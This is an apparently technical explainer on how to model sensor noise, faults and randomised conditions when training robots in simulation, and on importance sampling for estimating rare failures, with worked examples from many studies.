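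### Bias and drift in motion sensors

An inertial sensor measures acceleration and rotation. A robot can add up these readings to work out how far it has moved, but it also adds up their errors. Suppose a stationary robot takes 100 acceleration readings a second. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s² leads to a typical position error of about 18 centimetres after ten seconds, because most of the errors cancel. A constant bias of 0.05 m/s² leads to an error of ½ × 0.05 × 10² = 2.5 metres over the same time.

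The standard model of inertial-sensor noise, which *Feeling the Space* (2026) uses to create motion data for indoor scenes, combines independent noise with a slowly drifting bias. Simulators do not always include the drift. *Beyond Shallow-Water Photorealism* (2026) compared the inertial sensor in Stonefish, a simulator for underwater robots, with more than nine hours of readings from a real one, using the Allan variance, which measures how much the averages of neighbouring time windows differ. Lengthening the windows brings these averages steadily closer together if the noise is independent, but drift eventually moves them apart again. The original simulated sensor produced almost nothing but independent noise, while a new version with drift closely followed the real sensor's curve. The comparison covered only the sensor readings, so it does not show how much a trained system would benefit.

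Developers who start from real recordings often add Gaussian noise to every reading, which is called jittering. *Physically Plausible Data Augmentations for Wearable IMU-based Human Activity Recognition* (2025) points out that this leaves out sensor bias. Jittering also adds noise to readings that are already noisy, so it cannot imitate a less noisy sensor. Developers can instead simulate clean motion, then add one bias drawn for each run and new noise drawn at each time step.

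### Missing and mixed lidar returns

When a lidar pulse comes back too weak, the sensor gets no reading and leaves a gap in the scan, which often happens with car windows. In *DRUM*, Miyawaki, Nakashima and colleagues (2026) tested how much these gaps matter. They trained the same network on simulated scans with different kinds of gaps, then had it mark the cars and pedestrians in real scans. The score for each class is the number of points the network correctly assigns to it, divided by all the points that belong to the class or that the network assigns to it.

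| Missing returns in the training scans | Cars | Pedestrians | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Random, at the average real rate | 55.2% | 25.1% | 40.2% |
| Random, at the average rate for each part of the scan | 59.0% | 22.5% | 40.7% |
| Pattern learned from real scans | 66.5% | 26.9% | 46.7% |

The network was useless on real scans when its training data had no gaps. Removing points at random provided most of the improvement, and it requires only one measured number and almost no computing time. The learned pattern of gaps helped mainly with cars, probably because it put the gaps around their windows.

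Lidar can also report surfaces that do not exist. A laser beam widens with distance, so at the edge of an object, part of the beam may hit the object and the rest the background. The sensor then reports a distance somewhere between the two. This is a serious problem for the robot in *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (Ongan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It swings along monkey bars only a few centimetres thick, so many of its readings come from edges.

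Ongan and colleagues chose which disturbances to simulate by examining the real sensor's output. Their simulator treats a point as an edge if its distance differs from a neighbour's by more than 10 centimetres. It removes 5% of the edge points and mixes another 20% with the background using r′ = (1 − m)r + m × r_background, where r is the distance to the point, r_background is the distance to the background and m is a random number between 0 and 0.7. With a bar at 1 metre, a background at 1.4 metres and m = 0.5, the reading is 1.2 metres, where there is only air. The simulator also adds Gaussian noise of 2 centimetres to every distance and varies the sensor's mounting angle by up to 5 degrees and its position by up to 2 centimetres.

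The real robot completed the sequence of jumping up, swinging and jumping down in 14 of 15 attempts. The researchers did not train a version without the lidar noise, so it is unclear how much the noise contributed. They found that the jump drew enough current to shut the robot down until they modelled the drop in battery voltage and penalised it in training.

### Delays and faults that last

A late reading always places a moving object behind its true position, so random position noise cannot imitate a delay. To imitate one, a simulator can store past readings and pass them on late. Ongan and colleagues used a simpler method, in which the simulator repeats the previous lidar frame with a probability of 10%.

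Faults also often last for some time. The model of a persistent fault uses the rate at which faults start, their average duration and the length of a time step. If blackouts start at a rate of 0.01 per second and last 30 seconds on average, the sensor is dark about 23% of the time. A simulator could also reach 23% by dropping each frame independently, but the chance that any given ten frames in a row are missing would then be about 1 in 2.4 million. At 50 frames a second, gaps of a fifth of a second would be extremely rare, and a model trained on this data would learn that it can wait for the next frame.

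Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuRIO*, measured how much this difference matters. Their neural network estimates where the robots in a team are relative to one another, using camera bearings (the directions in which the robots see each other), distances measured by radio, and inertial readings. They trained it on 400 five-minute simulated sequences and tested it on 24 real recordings without further training. They set the simulator's parameters using separate recordings from the same kind of device. They then changed one part of the simulator at a time and retrained the network.

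| Training simulator | Position error on real recordings |
|---|---|
| Complete, with persistent faults | 14.1 cm |
| Faults independent from frame to frame | 23.7 cm |
| No missing camera bearings | 20.4 cm |
| No missing radio distances | 20.2 cm |
| No false camera bearings or mistaken identities | 19.1 cm |
| No errors in the direction of gravity | 15.2 cm |
| No bias or outliers in radio distances | 14.6 cm |
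| No bias, drift or vibration in inertial readings | 14.2 cm |

Making the faults independent increased the error more than removing any one kind of disturbance did. When the robots had a clear view of each other, the error rose only slightly, from 8.0 to 8.7 centimetres. In the recordings with ten devices, it rose from 14.6 to 34.4 centimetres.

The network can learn from persistent faults because it stores a memory of earlier readings. When Li and colleagues removed all of its memory, the average error exceeded one metre. A model that processes each frame separately cannot distinguish the start of a long blackout from a single missing frame, so realistic timing would probably help it much less.

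Leaving out inertial bias and drift made almost no difference, probably because the camera and radio measurements keep correcting the position. In a robot that relies on inertial readings alone, these errors can grow to metres. The effort worth putting into a noise model therefore depends on what else the system can measure.

### Noise that enters before the signal is processed

Where noise is added matters most when later processing changes the signal and the noise together. Wi-Fi receivers are a well-documented example. To decode a message, a receiver estimates how the surroundings have changed the signal in each of many narrow frequency bands, called subcarriers. Researchers use these estimates, known as channel state information, to detect movement in a room or a jammer on the network. Recording real jamming requires a controlled environment and permission to transmit interference, so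 developers often add Gaussian noise to clean estimates instead.

Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *CSI Simulation*, compared adding noise to the finished estimates with real jamming, using six ordinary receivers in two indoor environments. Real interference enters at the antenna. Before the receiver digitises the signal, its automatic gain control lowers the amplification if the total power is too high. The output is therefore roughly g × (signal + interference), where g is the gain, which falls as the interference grows. Adding noise to the finished estimates assumes that g stays the same.

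For example, suppose jamming quadruples the total power and the gain control halves the amplification to compensate. The wanted signal then comes out at half its previous amplitude, while the typical total amplitude stays the same. Adding noise as powerful as the jamming to the clean output would instead leave the wanted signal at full amplitude and double the typical total amplitude. Changing the noise level would not correct this, because adding noise cannot shrink the wanted signal.

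Bouferroum and colleagues did not try to model the electronics. They recorded each receiver with and without jamming and measured how the amplitudes changed. Their simulator applies this change to new clean recordings, beginning with quantile mapping. For each subcarrier, this replaces an amplitude with the one that has the same rank in the jammed recording:

new amplitude = F_jammed⁻¹(F_clean(old amplitude))

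F gives the share of recorded amplitudes that are no higher than a given value. If 70% of the clean amplitudes are below 12 and 70% of the jammed ones are below 9, then 12 becomes 9. This reproduces a distribution of any shape. *VSMP-IMU* (2026) uses a similar rank-based method to match synthetic motion data to real sensors.

Quantile mapping treats each subcarrier separately, but gain control affects all of them at once. The simulator therefore also draws random scores that are correlated across the subcarriers in the same way as the jammed amplitudes. A time filter makes successive scores resemble each other:

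sₜ = φ × sₜ₋₁ + √(1 − φ²) × zₜ

Here s is the filtered score, z is the newly drawn score, and φ is the similarity between successive frames in the jammed recording. The square root keeps the spread of the scores constant.

The last step reorders the amplitudes so that their ranks match those of the scores. If a subcarrier has amplitudes 4, 6 and 9 and its scores for three moments are −0.5, 1.2 and 0.1, the new order is 4, 9, 6. A subcarrier with similar scores will also have its highest amplitude at the second moment. Reordering doesn't change the values themselves, so it preserves the distribution from the quantile mapping.

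The researchers then trained five types of detector on each kind of simulated data and tested them on real jamming at five receiver positions. They used the weakest jamming recorded in that laboratory, which is the hardest to detect. The amplitude error in the table is the average distance the simulated amplitudes would have to shift to match the real distribution. It comes from a separate test with stronger jamming.

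| Training data | Amplitude error | Average AUC on real jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise added to the output | 3.09 | 0.522 |
| Rescaled signal with correlated noise | 0.82 | 0.826 |
| The same, with reordering | 0.82 | 0.824 |
| Quantile mapping, time filter and reordering | 0.39 | 0.904 |
| Real jamming | – | 0.967 |

An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so the detectors trained on Gaussian noise had learned almost nothing useful. Three of the five types did worse than guessing. Bouferroum and colleagues explain that the added noise exaggerates how much jamming changes the amplitudes, so the detectors learned decision boundaries that misclassify real data.

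Most of the improvement came from rescaling each subcarrier to the right average power. Reordering greatly improved a combined measure of realism, but adding it to the rescaled signal did not improve detection. The detectors used only the average amplitude of each subcarrier, so they could hardly benefit from realistic correlations. Reordering would also be a problem for tasks such as gesture recognition, because the new order comes from random scores and the amplitudes no longer follow the events in the clean recording.

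The calibration needs one 15-minute recording with and without jamming. The simulator can then transform any number of clean recordings from the same position. The calibration does not work for other positions, because the gain depends on the total received power, which changes with the position and orientation of the device. With its own calibration, each receiver had a combined error of 1.1 to 1.3. When the researchers calibrated the simulator on the other receivers, the error rose to 5.8, no better than the 2.6 to 5.7 for Gaussian noise. Each new position therefore needs its own recording, so the method reduces the need for real jamming but does not remove it.

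### Calibrating the measurement that reveals a fault

A simulator that produces many measurements may need to model only one of them accurately. *FactoryNet* (Petersen, Jawahar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with industrial robot arms. Detectors trained on its standard simulation could not reliably recognise faults on either of two real robots, and statistically adjusting the simulated data to resemble the real data did not help.

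They then calibrated the simulator for one fault on one robot, in which the box weighed 1.2 kilograms instead of 0.6. They gave it the real weights, the moment at which the arm takes up the load, and the way the robot's controller compensates for it. A detector trained only on this simulation recognised the fault from the real motor current with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.61 before the calibration. The motor current was a good choice because a heavier box takes more force to lift, while the controller keeps the arm's movement almost the same.

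The small differences between the commanded and the actual movement also contain some information about the load. Using them required the simulator to imitate the irregular timing of the real data recorder. If the recorder logs a position slightly late, a moving arm appears to be off course, and the apparent error grows with the arm's speed. With regular timing, the AUC for these differences was 0.59. It rose to 0.73 with independent random noise and to 0.79 with a model of the timing errors. A detector trained on real data reached 0.94. The uncertainty is about 0.06 to 0.08 either way, so the timing model may not be better than random noise.

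This is a single case, and Petersen and colleagues needed real recordings of the fault for the calibration, although simulated faults are mainly meant to replace such recordings. The real normal and faulty runs also differed in how long the gripper paused, which may have affected the result even though the main tests excluded those pauses. The calibration did not work on the second robot, where the AUC for motor current was 0.42. The only comparable fault there was a weight attached to the arm, which shifted the current in the opposite direction.

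### Learning the noise from recordings

If no formula describes the noise well enough, developers can train a generative model to turn clean data into realistic data. *Stable-Sim2Real* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this for depth images, which record the distance to each point in a scene. It uses 10,412 digital objects, such as chairs and tables, that artists matched to real scans. The model learns only the difference between the clean and the real depth and adds it to the clean image, which preserves the object's shape better than generating the whole image.

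The first version spread the noise too evenly, whereas real depth noise is stronger in some areas than in others. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to tell generated patches from real ones. A second model focused on the patches that the classifier identified as generated.

The test was to train a network to reconstruct complete objects from partial scans, using no real scans in training. For chairs, the reconstructions overlapped with the true shape by 19.4% when the training data contained simple random disturbances. The overlap was 19.3% and 20.3% with noise from two older kinds of generative model, 23.3% with a standard diffusion model, and 27.1% with the new method. A learned noise model is therefore not necessarily better than random noise.

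Matched pairs of clean and real data are rare, but *DRUM*, the method behind the learned lidar gaps, needs only unlabelled real scans. Miyawaki and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, to produce realistic scans, then steered its output towards a simulated scene. The method steers only the points where the model predicts a return, because the simulated scan has no gaps and steering every point would fill them all in. It then restores the original simulated distances but keeps the generated gaps, so every remaining point still has the right label.

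The generated scans were also useful alongside real ones. In a test with 19 object classes, a network trained on all the labelled real scans scored 36.7%, while one trained on generated scans and a fifth of the real ones scored 37.1%. But the method takes about eight seconds per scan, so generating 100,000 scans on one graphics card would take more than nine days.

Formulas and learned models can also be combined. *Towards General Low-Light Raw Noise Synthesis and Modeling* (2023) keeps the physical formula for shot noise and uses a generative model only for the electronic noise, which is harder to describe. The model therefore has less to learn, but it still needs recordings that cover the relevant conditions, because a model trained only on dry days has no basis for generating the effects of rain.

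## How much noise is enough, and can there be too much?

Noise that has the right form and enters at the right point can still be too weak or too strong. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested different amounts of noise using the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across. Its eight infrared sensors detect nearby objects and can also measure ambient light. The researchers built their simulator from measurements of how the real sensors and wheels responded and how much those responses varied.

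The researchers used artificial evolution to develop small neural networks that controlled the robot. This method starts with random networks, scores them on a task in simulation, and gradually replaces the weaker ones with altered combinations of the stronger ones. The two tasks were to cover as much ground as possible without hitting obstacles and to drive towards a lamp. For each task, they ran the process five times without noise, five times with noise at the measured level and five times with noise at twice the measured standard deviation, for 30 runs in total. They then copied the controllers to the real robot and gave each one a mark out of ten for the quality of its simulated behaviour and another for how closely its real behaviour matched.

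| Task | Average mark for | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | Match with reality | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Quality in simulation | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Light seeking | Match with reality | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Light seeking | Quality in simulation | 6.4 | 6.8 | 5.8 |

The measured noise level did best in every row, but the evidence is limited. The researchers scored the behaviour themselves, by eye, and each average comes from only five runs. The individual marks also overlap. In light seeking, the marks for the match ranged from 4 to 8 without noise and from 6 to 10 at the measured level. Excluding one very poor controller would have raised the average for double noise, but only to 6.25.

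Jakobi and colleagues thought it was probably a coincidence that the same noise level gave both the best match and the best simulated behaviour. Without noise, evolution tended to produce strategies that did extremely well from some starting positions and extremely badly from others. With double noise, the same network could get very different scores in two identical tests, which made it hard to select the better networks. Each score came from only two trials of 20 simulated seconds. More trials would have made the scores more reliable, but each run would have taken longer.

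### Controllers that relied on the wrong amount of noise

One of the controllers that evolved without noise always turned exactly 90 degrees. In simulation, this kept the robot, which scored well even though its network was blind on one side, on a fixed route around the room. The real Khepera never responded exactly the same way twice, so it left the route and hit objects.

A light-seeking controller failed for the opposite reason. It used one light sensor on each side of the robot, and each sensor drove the wheel on the other side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors received little light, and their signals were too weak to drive the wheels forward together. In simulation, the doubled noise pushed both signals over the threshold often enough to move the robot forward, but the real noise was too weak to do this. The real robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp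 very slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall. Its simulated behaviour scored 7 out of 10, but the match with reality scored only 2.

Extra noise therefore doesn't automatically provide a safety margin. If it is present in every trial, training can exploit it, just as it exploited the lack of noise that made exact 90-degree turns possible.

### Why input noise makes a model smoother

Too much noise can also do harm in a more ordinary way, by making a model respond too weakly to its inputs. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed why. Suppose a model f predicts a target t from an input x, and training minimises the average squared error. Noise injection adds a random number e to x, with an average of zero and a variance of s². If e is small, the output is approximately

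f(x + e) ≈ f(x) + e f′(x) + ½ e² f″(x)

Here f′ is the slope of the model at x, and f″ is the rate at which the slope changes. The next step is to subtract t, square the result and average over the noise. Terms that contain a single e disappear because e averages to zero, and e² becomes s². Leaving out higher powers of e gives

average of (f(x + e) − t)² ≈ (f(x) − t)² + s² f′(x)² + s² (f(x) − t) f″(x)

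The last term hardly matters at the end of training if the model is flexible enough. For each x, the best prediction is then very close to the average target, so the positive and negative values of f(x) − t almost cancel. This leaves the ordinary error plus s² times the squared slope. Training on noisy inputs therefore has the same effect as training on clean inputs with a penalty for steepness. With several inputs, the penalty is the sum of the squared slopes (the squared gradient). Penalties of this kind are called Tikhonov regularisation, the term used in the paper's title.

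Linear regression shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the target equals x, x has an average of zero and a variance of v, and the model is f(x) = wx. A straight line has no curvature, so the formula is exact even for strong noise, and the average error is

(w − 1)² v + w² s²

This is smallest at w = v / (v + s²). The weight falls from 1 to 0.99 if the noise has a tenth of the signal's standard deviation, and to one half if the two standard deviations are equal.

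Whether a smaller weight helps depends on how noisy the input is in use. The table gives the average squared error in use for a signal with variance 1 and the three noise levels from the Khepera experiments. "Half as large" refers to the standard deviation.

| Noise in training | Real noise half as large as the signal | Real noise as large as the signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Same as real noise | 0.20 | 0.50 |
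| Twice the real standard deviation | 0.31 | 0.68 |

The correct level is best in both columns. Doubling the noise is worse than leaving it out when the real noise is mild, but much better when it is strong. In this example, the two mistakes are equally bad when the variance of the real noise is half that of the signal. A developer who can't measure the noise therefore can't assume that a high guess is safer than a low one.

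The smoothness penalty from random input noise makes the model less sensitive to small changes in every direction the noise covers, including directions in which the output should change abruptly. It provides no information about other kinds of disturbance. In the spacecraft study, for example, added blur, glare and noise reduced the error under soft light but had no clear effect under harsh light.

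### Fixed and learned noise in a radar simulator

In *HybridSim*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of setting the noise level for a radar that recognises what a person is doing. Their simulator computes the radar signal that a moving body reflects, both directly and by way of the walls. They fitted it to recordings of one person in one room. They then simulated a second person performing eight actions, such as lunging, walking in a circle and swinging the arms, and trained a classifier on this simulated data alone. They tested the classifier on real recordings of the second person performing the same actions.

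The fixed noise had a standard deviation of 2.5% of the signal's average strength, a rough estimate from real data. In the learned version, the researchers fitted the noise level, along with other values, to the real recordings. They also tested two older simulators, RF-Genesis and mmGPE, with the fixed noise.

| Simulator | Noise | Accuracy on real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| RF-Genesis | Fixed | 30.68% |
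| mmGPE | Fixed | 54.22% |
| HybridSim | None | 72.79% |
| HybridSim | Fixed | 90.51% |
| HybridSim | Learned | 92.07% |

A small amount of noise raised the accuracy by almost 18 percentage points. Xiong and colleagues explain that, without it, the classifier adapted to an unrealistically clean background. For this task, a rough measurement provided nearly all of the benefit, and learning the exact level added only 1.6 points. That difference may not be reliable, because the full system scored 97% on another person, so results vary more between people than between these two settings.

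The older simulators did worse with noise than HybridSim did without it, so noise could not make up for an inaccurate model of the reflections. The study did not test noise well above the measured level, so it does not show how much would be too much.

### Making everything else unreliable

Measuring the noise does not help with the parts of a simulator that are wrong in unknown ways. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) instead proposes modelling only what the task needs and making everything else too unreliable to exploit.

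The developer models the few interactions between the robot and its surroundings that are sufficient for the task, such as how the infrared sensors respond to a straight wall. The simulator also has to produce values for everything else, but these change at random from one trial to the next, so a controller that relies on any of them will eventually fail. The modelled interactions also change slightly between trials, by about as much as the developer thinks the model could be wrong. A controller that still succeeds in trial after trial probably uses only the modelled interactions and tolerates their errors. Jakobi argued that these two properties are enough for it to work in reality.

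The noise level has to change between trials, not only within them. The jittering light seeker could rely on the doubled noise because it was there in every trial. If the noise had been strong in some trials and weak in others, a controller that needed strong noise would have scored badly in the trials with weak noise. Ordinary sensor noise still belongs in every trial, because real sensors have it.

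Jakobi first tried this with a Khepera robot in a T-shaped maze. A light shone from one side as the robot drove down a corridor, and the robot had to remember which side and turn that way at the junction. The simulator had about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers, and it represented the maze as two separate, endless straight corridors. After the robot drove down the first, the simulator turned it by 90 degrees and put it in the middle of the second, where it faced a wall with open space on both sides, as it would at a real junction.

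The simulator had a wall behind the robot where a real junction has an opening, so it made the sensor readings from that wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. It also varied the corridor's length, its width (between 13 and 23 centimetres), the length of the lit section and the robot's starting direction. To allow for errors in the model of the robot, the simulator made the wheels pull slightly to one side and changed how strongly the infrared sensors responded.

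One of the resulting controllers completed all 60 trials on the real robot. Twenty of these were in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in training.

The second task was to steer a robot with a camera towards a white triangle and not a white square, under lamps that flashed at different rates. In the simulator, pixels had values from 0 to 13 if they showed a black wall, 14 or 15 if they showed a white shape, and anything from 0 to 15 if they showed the floor or ceiling. How the values varied within these limits changed between trials. The controller succeeded in 195 of 200 real trials, and three of the five failures were because it ran out of time. Other researchers had earlier evolved controllers directly on the real robot. These were about 80% reliable in suitable lighting and failed completely under the flashing lamps.

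| | Careful measurement (1995) | Minimal simulation (1997) |
|---|---|---|
| What the simulator models | All features that seemed important, fitted to measurements | Only what the task needs, often roughly |
| What varies | Sensor and motor noise within each trial | Sensor or motor noise within each trial, and many other features between trials |
| Condition for success | The model and its noise are close to reality | The controller ignores everything unmodelled and tolerates errors in the rest |
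| Simulated time per run | About 11 hours | 17 months for the maze, 3 years for the shapes |
| Computing time per run | 40 minutes to 1 hour | 4 hours for the maze, 12 hours for the shapes |

The minimal simulator of the maze ran about 3,000 times faster than real time, compared with about 17 times for obstacle avoidance in the measured simulator, although it also ran on a newer computer. This speed was necessary because the tasks were harder and each controller had to be tested under many conditions.

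The random variation also made learning harder. Jakobi first tried to recognise the shapes with the type of network from the earlier experiments, but repeated runs produced no reliable controller and he had to switch to another type. A developer can also remove so much from the simulation that the task becomes impossible, or overlook an accidental regularity that should have varied. The real trials tested only one controller for each of the two tasks, so they show how reliable those controllers were, but not how often the method succeeds. The method works only if the task depends on a few interactions that are easy to model. Jakobi had not yet tried it on walking robots.

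### Choosing the ranges for domain randomisation

Current robot training varies a simulator's settings in much the same way, under the name domain randomisation. *Physical AI* cites Tobin and colleagues (2017) and Peng and colleagues (2018) as early work on randomising the appearance and the physics of simulated scenes. Training looks for the policy with the highest average score over many versions of the simulator:

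maximise over θ: average of J(θ, ξ), with ξ drawn from p

Here θ stands for the policy's weights, ξ for the settings of one simulated world, and J for the policy's score in that world. The developer has to choose p, which determines how often each combination of settings occurs.

Developers usually start from measurements or the manufacturer's data and allow some variation around them. Even if every range contains the true value, most of the simulated worlds can be unrealistic. If a developer varies ten settings independently and half of each range is realistic, only one simulated world in 1,024 is realistic in all ten respects. Related settings should therefore vary together. For example, a material's appearance and its friction are related, so a floor that looks like ice should be slippery.

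Developers can also let the simulator widen the ranges as the policy improves. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) trained controllers for many different robot bodies and started the ranges at zero. The ranges grew by 1% of their final width whenever a robot finished a run without falling and kept its average speed error below 0.4 metres per second, and otherwise shrank by the same amount. This let the robots learn to walk before they had to cope with disturbances. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a version in which the ranges keep expanding as long as the policy succeeds. OpenAI used it to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. In real-world tests, the hand solved cubes that needed 15 turns in six of ten attempts and cubes that needed 26 turns in two of ten. Widening the ranges this way shows how much variation a policy can handle, which may be more or less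 than reality contains.

Real recordings can provide a better guide. *Physical AI* reviews a method called SimOpt, in which developers run the current policy in simulation and on the real robot, adjust the distribution of simulator settings until the two sets of runs agree, retrain the policy and repeat. Policies trained this way could open a real drawer and put a swinging peg into a hole. Fitting a distribution has an advantage over fitting a single best simulator, because different combinations of motor strength and payload can produce almost identical movements. The recordings cannot show which combination is correct, so the policy should be able to handle all of them. However, a distribution fitted to one policy's movements may be wrong for movements the policy never makes.

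### What happens when the ranges are too wide

A policy that has to work in every simulated world may behave as if it were always in the worst one. Suppose a robot must be able to stop within 2 metres and cannot tell how slippery the floor is. Its stopping distance is v² / (2μg), where v is its speed, μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 m/s². If μ varies between 0.6 and 0.8 in training, the robot can safely drive at 4.9 m/s. If the range extends down to 0.1, the safe speed falls to 2.0 m/s. On a real floor with a coefficient of 0.7, a robot trained on the wider range would drive less than half as fast without preventing any accidents.

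*Physical AI* also warns that overly wide ranges make policies cautious without fixing the failures that occur in real use. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, describe the choice of range as a balance between how many conditions a policy can handle and how well it performs.

A policy can avoid some of this caution if it infers the current conditions from its recent observations. A robot that detects its feet slipping can slow down on ice and still walk quickly on carpet. Such a policy needs a memory, as did the network that learned to handle persistent sensor faults. Its training also has to include changes during a run, such as a load added halfway through.

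Wider ranges don't help if the simulator lacks the relevant effect. Cha and colleagues point out that changing a robot's simulated mass, friction or motor strength has the same effect as adding an extra torque (turning force) at its joints. The simulator's equations limit the forms this torque can take. For example, some motors resist more at certain angles than at others, and no value of an ordinary friction setting can reproduce this.

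A small neural network therefore generates the extra torque from the robot's current state. The simulator redraws the network's random weights at the start of each run, and a fixed limit keeps the torque from becoming too large. The network doesn't imitate any particular real error, so the method needs no recordings from the robot. The policy learns to cope with a wide variety of errors that depend on the robot's movements. In simulation and on TOCABI, a 1.8-metre, 100-kilogram humanoid robot, the policy was more robust than policies trained with existing methods.

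### Evidence from legged robots

Legged robots provide the strongest evidence that randomised simulation can be sufficient. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical case. The researchers trained policies on 4,096 simulated robots in parallel and gradually raised the minimum delay between a command and its execution from two time steps to five. The policies then ran on the real robot without further training, even though the robot could not measure its forward speed and the policies had to infer it from recent observations.

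Object-handling tasks are harder because contact, soft materials and camera images are difficult to simulate. *Physical AI* notes that developers usually add some real data for these tasks. But *Zero-HLM* (2026) reports that humanoid robots trained only in simulation succeeded more often than robots trained on real data, on average across three long tasks that required moving around and handling objects. Simulating more scene arrangements further improved the real-world results. Adding real data did not always help, and the simulated images still differed noticeably from the real ones.

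Successful transfer does not show that every randomised setting was useful. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports no clear benefit from randomising the strength of the motors' responses, which did not improve the success rate on real trails. Varying the bicycle's initial motion was very useful, but for a different reason: it helped the policy discover almost immediately how to ride forward without falling. Policies trained with and without randomisation performed about equally well in simulation. This comparison cannot show whether randomisation helps in reality, because the simulator lacks the differences that randomisation is meant to prepare the policy for.

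More accurate modelling can also work better than randomisation. *Physical AI* describes ASAP, a method in which developers record a humanoid robot's real movements, train a network to correct the simulator's errors, and continue training the policy in the corrected simulator. In tests on fast, agile movements, ASAP was more accurate than domain randomisation. However, it needs a policy that already works well enough to run on the real robot.

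Tests on the real robot can also show which disturbance is missing from the simulation. *HuMBLE* (2026) reports that a Unitree G1 humanoid's ankles were too stiff when it first ran the policy, so rough ground was added to the simulation. Training began on flat ground so that the robot could learn a natural style of movement before it faced uneven terrain.

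## How can rare events be included without distorting everything else?

Adding noise to ordinary scenarios does not produce rare events. If a simulator draws every condition at its real frequency, rare events are as rare in simulation as on the road. Developers can make them more common, but the data then no longer reflects how often they happen. Testers can correct for this by weighting the results. Developers who train a model on such data have to correct the model's output instead.

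### How many runs a rare failure takes

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each simulated run. In n independent runs, a tester sees about np failures, give or take √(np). The relative error of the estimated failure probability is therefore about 1/√(np), and reducing it to e takes

n ≈ 1 / (p × e²)

runs. An error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which means 100 million runs if the system fails once in a million.

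Often a tester sees no failures. If each run independently fails with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n runs without a failure, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is a good approximation for more than about 30 runs.

| Failure probability | Runs to estimate it within 10% | Failure-free runs to show that it is lower |
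|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 3 billion |

Neither formula covers failures that the simulator cannot produce. A driving system might complete three million runs without a crash only because the simulated lidar never breaks down.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws scenarios from a distribution in which failures are common and gives each run a weight. If p(x) is the true probability density of scenario x and q(x) is the density the tester used, then

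estimated failure probability = (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all runs that failed

If the tester makes a scenario 1,000 times as common as it is in reality, each failure in that scenario counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimated failure rate is right on average as long as the tester's sampling distribution, q(x), is above zero wherever a failure is possible.

For example, suppose that the strength of a gust, measured in standard deviations, follows a standard bell curve, and that a drone crashes if the gust exceeds 4.75. The probability of this is 1.02 in a million, so plain simulation would take about 98 million runs for an error of 10%. The tester can instead draw gusts from a bell curve of the same width centred on 4.75. About half of the runs then end in a crash, and a gust of strength x has the weight

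p(x)/q(x) = exp(4.75²/2 − 4.75x)

The weight is 0.0000126 for a gust of 4.75, 0.0000038 for a gust of 5 and 0.00000003 for a gust of 6. Averaging the weights over all runs, with runs that don't crash counted as zero, gives a crash probability of 1.02 in a million. The average squared weight is 6.4 times the square of this probability. Subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of 5.4 per run, so a relative standard error of 10% requires 5.4 / 0.1², or about 540 runs.

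### Precise estimates of the wrong number

If the drone also crashes in gusts below −4.75, which come from the other side, the true crash probability doubles to 2.03 in a million. The tester who samples around 4.75 still gets about 1.02 in a million, with an apparent error of 10%. In theory the estimate is still right on average, because a gust below −4.75 would have a weight of at least 500 trillion, but this sampler would produce such a gust only about once in 10²¹ runs.

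Automatic methods can make the same mistake. In *Monte Carlo*, a lecture on importance sampling, Owen (2018) describes a popular method that repeatedly moves the sampling distribution towards the failures it has already found. In Owen's example, a failure occurs if either of two normally distributed variables exceeds 6. The method moved towards one of the two failure regions and reported about half the true probability. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates how often language models produce harmful text, also warns that a sampler can produce many more failures and still give a useless estimate if it misses the ones that are likely in reality.

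The estimated error comes from the same runs, so it does not reveal the problem. The blog post *importance sampling with infinite variance* quotes a related criticism of the common practice of stopping once the estimated variance is small. This condition is likely to be met after a number of runs that depends only on the chosen tolerance, although some problems need far more.

A tester can also change too much at once. Owen estimated the chance that a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days, when the average is about 18. The first attempt made every task four times as long on average. A useful check is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted runs that would be about as informative:

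effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size for Owen's 10,000 runs was 4.9, and a single run had 43% of the total weight. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks whose delay holds up the whole project, because lengthening the other six had mostly added variation to the weights. With 200,000 runs, this gave a probability of 3.2 in 100,000 with a standard error of about 1%. A simulated drive has the same problem on a larger scale, because its weight is multiplied by another factor for every time step at which the tester changed something.

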